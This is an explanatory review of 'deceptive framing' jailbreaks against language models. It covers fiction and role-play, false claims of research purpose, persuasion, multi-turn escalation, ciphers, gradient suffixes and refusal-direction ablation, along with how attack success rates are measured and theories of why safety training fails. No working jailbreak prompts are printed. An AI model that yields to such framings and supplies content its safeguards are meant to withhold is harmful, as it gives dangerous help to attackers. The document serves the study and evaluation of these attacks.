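# Deceptive Framing of Requests to Language Models: How Well It Works With and Without Access to the Model's Internals

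## What deceptive framing is, and what an attacker can see

Deceptive framing is a way of getting a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker rewords or restructures the request in ordinary, readable language so that its purpose or content looks acceptable, but still asks for the same thing. For example, a chat model that refuses a plainly worded question may answer it in full when the question is part of a story or comes with a false reason for asking. Deceptive framing is one type of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent.

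In some other jailbreaks, an attacker who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, uses them to search for an input that works. Much of the research on deceptive framing compares it with such attacks and examines how much more an attacker can do with the weights than with wording alone.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes harmful material. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) notes that models will reproduce this material unless developers train them further.

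Safety training is the part of that further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It mainly uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization is a simpler method that adjusts the language model on the same kind of pairs without a reward model.

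Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write jailbreaks themselves and train the model to refuse them. But they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, with developers patching each weakness as attackers look for the next. Safety training also usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. It makes the model more likely to refuse, and attackers try to undo that with jailbreaks.

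A guardrail is a check outside the model's own training, such as a filter that reads the user's input or a classifier that reads the model's answer before the user sees it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the current practice of layering such measures, with training first, then guardrails in the finished product, then monitoring of how people use it. Anthropic, for example, surrounds its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and adds access controls, safety training and monitoring. The company sets these classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. An attacker facing such a product has to get a request past both the model and the guardrails, and a framing that gets past the model may still fail against the guardrails.

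The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The attack is direct because the attacker is the user, whereas in indirect prompt injection a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on someone else's behalf.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko give a formal definition. Let *f* be the model and *x* a harmful request, so that *f*(*x*) is a refusal. The attacker looks for an altered request *x′* such that *f*(*x′*) is an unsafe answer. The condition that the model refuses *x* is easy to overlook. Models answer some harmful requests with no attack at all, and a researcher who never tries the plain request cannot tell such cases from real jailbreaks. Deceptive framing also requires that *x′* ask for the same thing as *x*, which the formula leaves out.

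### Deceptive framing and its main kinds

The usual contrast to deceptive framing is the adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string that an attacker finds by computation and adds to a request. The request can stay in plain words. The best-known method for finding a suffix is GCG, from 2023, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes as refining one universal suffix for use on many requests. GCG uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Computing them requires the model's weights.

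Some attacks do not fit neatly into either category. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that compute their strings from the model's internals but still aim for fluent text. Other attackers encode a request, in a cipher for example. This requires no access to the weights, but the result is not readable language, so it is not deceptive framing in the strict sense.

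*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 272 studies of attacks and defences into a scheme that covers most of the framings in the literature. The oldest kind of framing is fiction and role-play. The user makes the request part of a story or an invented world, or gives the model a character to play who would naturally answer it.

Another kind of deceptive framing gives a false purpose or authority. The user might claim to be asking for research or teaching, or to hold a position that entitles them to an answer. This is hard to guard against because such claims are sometimes true. Anthropic observes that much professional security work looks exactly like an attack, and differs only in who is doing it and whether they are authorized. A chat model usually can't check either.

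Persuasion works on the model much as it would on a person, through emotional appeals, arguments or expert endorsements. One set of attacks that Wu and colleagues review uses 40 persuasion techniques.

A user can make a lighter change by altering the request's tense or genre, which means putting it in the past, making it hypothetical, or asking for the same content as a different type of writing. Altering the format or task is a greater change. The user gives the model a task that uses the harmful content, such as translating it, summarizing it or completing a piece of code that includes it.

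Finally, the user can spread the request over several turns, with each message looking harmless by itself. In some versions, the harmful purpose appears only when the messages are read together, while in others each message goes a little further than the last.

Attackers mix these freely, so Hong and colleagues let a single attack carry several labels. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke the publicly known techniques into 67 building blocks, including encodings as well as framings, and counted over 100 million valid ways to combine them. It is therefore hard to tell which ingredient made a typical jailbreak succeed without an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

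### Three levels of access

Security researchers classify attackers by what they can see of the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines levels of access for people who inspect AI systems, and the same levels apply to attackers. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. One with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal states and compute with them. Grey-box access lies between the two and adds some information to black-box access, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word or details of the safeguards.

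With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to find which changes to an input are worth trying, while a black-box attacker has to guess and test. The attacker can also alter the model instead of the wording. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko review studies in which researchers switched off a small set of neurons, or removed a single direction from the model's internal activity, and the model stopped refusing, so that a plain request was enough. NIST treats control over a model separately from knowledge of it, since some companies let customers retrain a model through an online service without showing them its weights.

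Authors disagree about which attacks belong to the middle level. Hong and colleagues classify attacks that read word probabilities as grey-box, as does *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). Wu and colleagues classify them as white-box, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko as black-box. Two papers can therefore report different rates for "black-box attacks" partly because they include different attacks.

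The term "white-box" causes a more serious confusion, because authors apply it to both models and attacks. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can have white-box access to it. A white-box attack is one that uses the weights. An attacker can have the weights without using them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, types a role-play request into it and looks only at the reply is carrying out a black-box attack on an open-weight model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) pairs white-box attacks with open models and black-box attacks with commercial services such as ChatGPT, which is reasonable as a description of what usually happens.

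| | The attack uses only inputs and outputs | The attack uses weights or internal states |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed model** | A framing sent through the public interface | Outsiders cannot do this directly, but can compute a string on an open-weight model and send it to the closed one |
| **Open-weight model** | The same framing typed into a downloaded copy | A suffix computed on the model itself, or a change to its weights |

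Hong and colleagues call six of their test models black-box, meaning models reached through a company's service, and five white-box, meaning models run on the researchers' own machines. They ran the same 16 black-box attacks on all eleven models, and four further attacks that need the internals on the white-box models alone. The 16 attacks don't use the weights, so if one of them does better on the white-box models, the reason must lie in the models themselves, perhaps in their safety training or their ability to follow a complicated request. To measure how much access helps an attacker, a researcher has to compare, on the same model, attacks that use its internals with attacks that do not.

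The top right cell of the table is a mixed case. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* puts it in a separate category, white-box transferable attacks, in which the attacker has white-box access to a stand-in model and black-box access to the real target. According to NIST, this is how open-weight models can be used to attack closed systems. The attack depends on transfer, which means that an input made for one model also works on another.

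### Why framing suits an attacker who sees only text

An attacker with black-box access has little to work with besides language, but deceptive framing requires nothing else. The attacker can tell immediately from the reply whether an attempt worked, and a refusal often contains a hint about what to change. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) points out that white-box methods are often infeasible against proprietary models, and that the jailbreaks shared in online communities are mostly scenario templates because people can understand them and they work.

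The best evidence about who writes these prompts comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which traced jailbreaks to 803 user accounts on public platforms. About 79% of those accounts had shared only one jailbreak, and the paper concludes that most of the writers were amateurs. An amateur can read someone else's framing, understand it and adapt it to a new purpose, which is hardly possible with a string of computed symbols.

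Readability also affects the defender. A filter can look for a string of nonsense at the end of a question, because ordinary users wouldn't type one, but a deceptive framing looks like normal use. Shen and colleagues compared the meanings of jailbreaks with those of ordinary prompts and found that most jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests for games, stories and role-play. They warn that this makes detection by meaning difficult. But the developer's staff can also read a framing and train the model against it. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks before testing with them, because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of well-known ones.

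### Early history: from hand-written prompts to automated rewriting

The first wave of jailbreaks followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. This account is historical and covers models that are several generations old.

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The earliest large family, which appeared on Reddit in January 2023, told the model to play a character free of its maker's rules. Variants appeared in other communities within about a month. Later families were longer and added claims of special privileges, false statements about the model's situation and elaborate fictional settings. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary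 prompt. Some Discord groups asked members not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

Five of these hand-written texts reached an attack success rate of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning that the researchers judged the attack to have succeeded on 95% of the test questions. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks fell below a rate of 0.1. The most effective jailbreaks still had a rate of 0.477, which rose to 0.857 when the researchers changed a tenth of the words. The update seems to have blocked particular texts more than the ideas behind them.

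Because rewording could be enough to revive an old jailbreak, researchers began to automate the rewording. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) catalogues existing jailbreaks, reports on 92 people of varied backgrounds trying to write their own, and then presents a prototype that generates them automatically. Other researchers set one language model to attack another. In PAIR, the attacking model writes a framing and revises it based on the target's replies, and Wu and colleagues report that it could find a weakness in fewer than 20 queries. NIST notes that methods of this type need only query access and no human help. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, also began as a manual technique before its developers automated it. By then, *Jailbroken* (2023) had already traced the problem to conflicts between training goals and to gaps in what safety training covers.

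Developers have since blocked much of the early material, though unevenly. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across many harmful requests) for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers have asked the same three questions throughout. How often does deceptive framing work, on which models and according to whose measurements? How much more can an attacker do with the weights than with the public interface alone? Why does a framing written for one company's model so often work on another's?

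## How success is counted, and why published rates disagree

Success rates for the same attack, on the same models and requests, can differ by more than 90 percentage points depending only on what researchers count as a success. A published rate for deceptive framing therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

### Four rates from the same requests

Suppose a researcher puts *n* harmful requests to a model twice, first in plain words and then under attack. A judge, which may be a rule, a classifier or another language model, labels each answer harmful or safe. For each request, let *c* be 1 if the model answers the plain ("clean") version harmfully and 0 if it does not, and let *a* be the same for the attacked version. Hong and colleagues define four rates from these labels:

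- The **clean rate** is the number of requests with *c* = 1, divided by *n*.
- The **attack success rate** is the number with *a* = 1, divided by *n*.
- **Induced harmfulness** is the number with *c* = 0 and *a* = 1, divided by *n*.
- **Attack suppression** is the number with *c* = 1 and *a* = 0, divided by *n*.

All four have the same denominator, so they fit together:

attack success rate = clean rate + induced harmfulness − attack suppression

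Here is an invented example with 100 requests.

| | Harmful under attack | Safe under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful when asked plainly** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Safe when asked plainly** | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The clean rate is 30%, induced harmfulness is 25% and attack suppression is 20%, so the attack success rate is 35% (30 + 25 − 20). Used alone, the attack success rate overstates the attack's effect, because 10 of every 35 successes are requests the model also answers without the attack. Subtracting the clean rate leaves 5%, which understates the effect, because the attack turned 25% of the answers from safe to harmful.

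An attack can produce fewer harmful answers than a plain request. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model that Hong and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but only 24.8% on average across 16 attacks. In some cases they found, a model answered the plain request but could not understand the altered version. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a weak model rather than a safe one. The study's rates for plain requests are not typical, because Hong and colleagues chose half of the 100 requests from those that models tended to answer when asked plainly.

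### What counts as a harmful answer

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. This test is easy to run and repeatable, but it detects only refusals that begin with the expected words. Other researchers reused toxicity filters, which can miss a harmful answer written in neutral language. Newer studies increasingly use a language model to judge the answers.

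Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer that contained no listed refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

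The three scoring methods differed most on an attack that translates requests into languages rare in training data. Of 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), keyword matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the Qwen3 judge 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge.

The content of the answers explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, probably because the model treated translation as the task. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal, but the attacker learns nothing from them.

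A framing that sets the request in science fiction scored 0 of 150 with the classifier and 56 of 150 with the Qwen3 judge, so the Qwen3 judge is not always stricter, and readers cannot simply mark down the other figures. Whether persuasion or gradient search ranked higher also depended on the judge. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting.

A single judge can also give opposite verdicts on the same answers, depending on how the harmful behaviour is described. HarmBench, a widely used classifier, takes a description of the behaviour and the model's answer. Hong and colleagues ran it twice on 397 saved answers that one attack had drawn from Qwen3-8B. Four different models had helped to write the attack. When the description was the attack's altered prompt, HarmBench marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on the helper model. With the original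 plain request, it marked 3% to 18%. A GPT-based judge that received only the answers marked 27% to 61%.

The altered prompt's content may influence the classifier's verdict, while the plain request may mislead it by not matching an answer to a transformed task. The experiment covers one attack on one model and has no human labels, so it cannot show which figure is most accurate. But the same problem arises with any attack that changes how a request looks, as deceptive framing always does.

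### How accurate the judges are

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argued that many published jailbreaks were "empty" because the model stopped refusing but gave little of use. They found that existing evaluations significantly overstated success compared with human judgment. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, combines a set of forbidden questions with a judge that scores how useful an answer is.

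The judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0). It then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*v*) the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and combines them:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *v* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. Calculating a success rate also requires a threshold, and Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5.

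StrongREJECT is still widely used, but recent tests disagree about its accuracy. Mu compared six judges on 730 answers that already had human labels. StrongREJECT matched the human label 89.5% of the time on one dataset and 93.0% on the other. It came second both times to JADES, a newer judge that breaks the request into sub-questions and scores each one, which reached 92.3% and 95.2%. Judges that give one overall verdict did worse. One of them, JailbreakBench, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time on the second dataset, but humans had labelled only 64.7% of the answers it called successes as successes.

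*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports a much poorer result for the StrongREJECT judge. On StrongREJECT's own human-labelled answers, the judge's scores differed from the human scores by 0.38 to 0.39 on average, compared with about 0.19 for an ordinary language-model judge and about 0.15 for the paper's own new method. The two comparisons used different data, error measures and models to run the judges, so they do not directly contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues warn that evidence for a judge's accuracy does not automatically carry over when someone replaces the model behind it. A paper that uses StrongREJECT may therefore still report inaccurate scores.

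Human labels are also an imperfect standard. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers independently labelled the same 40 answers. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe overall, but only 0.54 on whether it legitimized the harmful act and 0.63 on whether it enabled it. One person then labelled the remaining 819 answers.

### Answers that are wrong: the jailbreak tax

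An answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. Few judges, human or automatic, have the expertise to notice this in a technical subject, and most harmful requests have no reference answer to check against.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They instructed or trained models to refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were correct. In another version, they reworded arithmetic problems to mention harmful subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse most of them.

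The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost in the process. Let *B* be the share of questions that the original model gets right, and *J* the share of correct answers among those that the jailbroken model gives. Then:

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

If a model gets 90% right normally and 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The jailbroken accuracy excludes refusals, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the attack gets an answer.

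The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight attacks, and an attack's success rate did not predict it. Under PAIR, the automated rewriting method, Llama 3.1 70B lost about nine tenths of its accuracy on school mathematics. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got an answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy across the attacks fell by up to 26%. When the researchers simply told the model to ignore the instruction to refuse, it lost no accuracy. The loss therefore came from the attacks, not from the training or instructions that made the models refuse.

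Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones, but this no longer holds for the strongest models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models at Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum length. The losses were larger on tasks that needed reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall.

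The studies differ in method as well as in models. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, so their averages do not describe readable framings alone. Attacks without a cipher generally reduced the stronger models' performance only a little, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance as a safeguard. Counting every non-refusal as a success probably overstates what attackers obtained from older models, but much less so for recent ones.

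### The effect of repeated tries

Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts (*p* = 1%). The chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and about 98% in 400, even though the chance on each attempt is still 1%.

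Real attacks often break these assumptions, since many use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Requests also differ in difficulty, so the formula doesn't work with an average rate. If a model always answers 10 of 100 requests and never answers the other 90, the success rate is 10% whether each request is tried once or 50 times. If a model instead has a 10% chance of answering each request on each attempt, the rate is also about 10% after one attempt, but more than 99% after 50.

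Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by asking Llama 2-7B the same 50 plain requests 100 times each, with no attack and with ordinary settings. In their main test, with one answer per request, all three scoring methods had found no successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. It was about 42% in an informal check by hand. Some of the supposed successes rejected in that check were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even the lower figures suggest that safety training made harmful answers from this old, small model unlikely but not impossible.

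Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack makes 50 attempts at each request and every answer is useless. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one answer as a success for about 39.5% of requests.

The number of attempts allowed can also change which method scores higher. On Vicuna, the science-fiction framing scored 32% with one answer per request, while an automated rewriting method scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five answers, the fiction framing scored 66% and the rewriting method 16%. The new limit also reduced the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

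### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and what the attacker can know and do. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying probabilities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its probability accurately, which it calls measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it had.

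They find a comparable mistake in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared an attack that varies a model's output settings with GCG, the gradient method. On a Llama 2 model, the reported success rates were 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for GCG. But the new attack's rate was based on the best of 392 answers per request, and GCG's on a single answer. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so comparing the two rates cannot show which attack is better.

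Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sampled 50 answers to each plain request from Llama 2 7B, with its output made more random than usual, and got a success rate of 0.83. In an earlier large comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, a jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should beat asking plainly 50 times, and few papers check whether it does.

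A success rate can be an invalid measure if the requests are not really harmful. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests had clean rates between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, and some were ordinary questions about dating apps or the business of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rates against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category.

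It can also fail because of the judge. Suppose the true success rate is *α*, and the judge correctly marks a share *t* of the real successes but wrongly marks a share *w* of the failures. On average it will report:

measured rate = *t* × *α* + *w* × (1 − *α*)

In one worked example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports a rate of 60%. For the second, it identifies 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports 46%. The models seem to differ by 14 points even though they are equally vulnerable.

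Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. A judge's error rate may also differ between attacks. Unreadable suffixes may confuse a model into giving off-topic or invented answers that judges mistake for successes. If so, a study comparing suffixes with readable framings would overstate how well the suffixes work, even with the same judge for both.

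A single confirmed jailbreak still proves that a vulnerability exists. The argument applies to percentages and to claims that one model is safer or one attack stronger than another.

### What to check before believing a rate

Both Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues give advice on reporting, and a reader can turn most of it into questions:

- Does the percentage count requests or individual answers? Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave this ambiguous, and that the published code often omits the calculation.
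- Did the researchers also send the plain requests to the same model, with as many attempts as the attack had?
- What else did the attack use? Two attacks with equal numbers of answers may still differ greatly in calls to helper models or in gradient calculations.
- Which model served as the judge, what score counted as a success, and did the judge see the plain request, the altered one or neither?
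- Has anyone compared the judge with human labels for each attack and each target model separately? A good overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter.
- Did the same model guide the attack and score the final answers? If so, the search may have found answers that suit that judge without being useful.
- Would answering the requests really do harm, and how many requests are there? With only 50, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.
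- When did the test take place, and on which version of the model? Companies change their hosted models, so Hong and colleagues treat results from them as measurements on a particular date.

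## Theories of why safety training misses reworded requests

Researchers have proposed several reasons why rewording a request can get an answer from a model safety-trained to refuse it. They have tested these ideas mostly on small open-weight models or on commercial models whose training they could not inspect.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken*, in which Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described two ways for safety training to fail.

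One theory is called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. For example, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 was based, rewards answers that people prefer but also penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. An attacker can exploit this by writing a request that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

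The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it can understand many requests that don't resemble the examples it learned to refuse, and it answers them as it would any other request.

| | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|
| **Framings that should work** | Those that set helpfulness or an instruction against refusal | Those that the model understands but that differ from its safety examples |
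| **Effect of a larger model** | The conflict remains, because it comes from the training objective | The gap may widen, because the model understands more kinds of input |
| **Possible remedy** | Change the objective, for example by including human values from the start of training | Extend safety training as fast as the model's abilities grow |

Giving a false purpose for a request mainly exploits competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of research or teaching in this category because they strengthen the model's tendency to help. Mismatched generalization better explains the effect of putting a request into an unusual format or task. Many framings probably use both. For example, a long role-play prompt gives the model many instructions to follow and may also describe a situation that its safety training never included.

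Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. One method imposed rules on the answer that made an ordinary refusal difficult, and GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers reversed the rules, GPT-4 answered no requests harmfully. The effect therefore depended on what the rules said, not just on the presence of rules, as competing objectives would predict.

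The effect of model size depended on the attack. GPT-4 could often read requests in a standard text encoding and answered 34% of them harmfully, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand them and answered only 3% harmfully. Role-play worked better on the weaker model. One popular prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

Training against one kind of framing also did little to stop the others. Role-play attacks almost never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. The model even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded.

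These results are consistent with the theory but don't establish it. Wei and colleagues call their confirmation indirect because they had no access to the models' training. Mismatched generalization is especially hard to test from outside, because after any successful attack one can easily suppose that the safety training missed that kind of input. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failures as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons particular jailbreaks work as insufficiently understood. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue that gaps in safety training are only part of the explanation, and that similarities in how models represent text also matter.

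Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve either problem. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues failed to find a universal jailbreak for two of the strongest models, but this does not contradict that argument, because developers have also changed their safety training and added guardrails. Wei and colleagues had already called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter cannot detect a harmful request that only the stronger model can read.

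### A proof that a misaligning prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to establish mathematically whether training can ever rule out jailbreaks. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = *α* × *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) × *P*₊

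Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to any text, *P*₋ is an ill-behaved source, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model reads a prompt. The mixture reflects the many kinds of writing a model learns from, some toxic and some polite. Safety training makes *α* small.

A prompt changes the weights. If *s* is the prompt, Bayes' rule gives the new odds in favour of the ill-behaved source:

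odds after the prompt = *α* / (1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)

A prompt that is much more typical of *P*₋ than of *P*₊ therefore makes the model continue as *P*₋ would, even if *α* was initially tiny.

Any distribution can be split into two parts like this, so the result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from *P*₋, each additional sentence must on average raise the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under *P*₋ to its probability under *P*₊ by more than some fixed amount *β*. The second is that *P*₋ is ill-behaved, with an average score no higher than some negative number *γ* after any prompt.

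Under these assumptions, for any small positive number *ε*, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. The proof guarantees one with a length, in sentences, of

(1 / *β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

This result is worrying because the guaranteed length depends on a logarithm. Suppose that *β* = 5, *ε* = 0.1 and the ill-behaved source has a weight of one in a million. The formula then gives a length of about 3.5 sentences. If better training cuts the weight a millionfold, to one in a trillion, the length rises by fewer than three sentences, to about 6.3.

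Other common precautions also force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't rule out an attack. If a developer puts instructions for good behaviour before the user's input, the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates *n* answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra (log *n*)/*β* sentences.

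The theorem does not show that an attacker can find such a prompt. Wolf and colleagues construct it from text drawn from *P*₋, which nobody can separate out of a real model. In their experiments on Llama 2 13B, they instead used text from a copy of the model that they had retrained to show the unwanted behaviour. A few sentences of this text were enough to shift the original model. But they tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, rather than the supply of dangerous instructions. The theorem also covers only the next sentence of the answer, whereas someone seeking technical help needs a long, accurate answer. And it does not account for a separate filter that could block the prompt or the answer.

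The theorem also describes deceptive framing poorly. The prompt in the proof works because it resembles ill-behaved text, while a deceptive framing is meant to look acceptable. The theorem therefore applies better to attacks that draw the model into a malicious character than to attacks that give a plausible professional reason for the request. More generally, the theorem implies that making a behaviour unlikely does not remove it.

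Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training may lower *α* but raise *β*, making bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. Their estimate of *β* was about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the same model before training. Newer formal work addresses other questions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for instance, derives the best result any training method could achieve with a given starting model and reward.

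### Training that mainly shapes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

The models Qi and colleagues studied refused in very uniform ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the base model, which has had no safety training, start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Safety training could therefore succeed in normal use by teaching the model little more than to begin its answers to harmful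 requests with a refusal.

One study compared the next-token predictions of safety-trained and base models at each point in the same harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

A model can look safe in testing even if training has changed only the probability of the first token of a harmful answer. The probability of the complete answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. If training reduces the first probability to 0, the product is 0, even if the second is still 1.

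Ordinary safety training does not teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The example answers that people write do not start with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model on its own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

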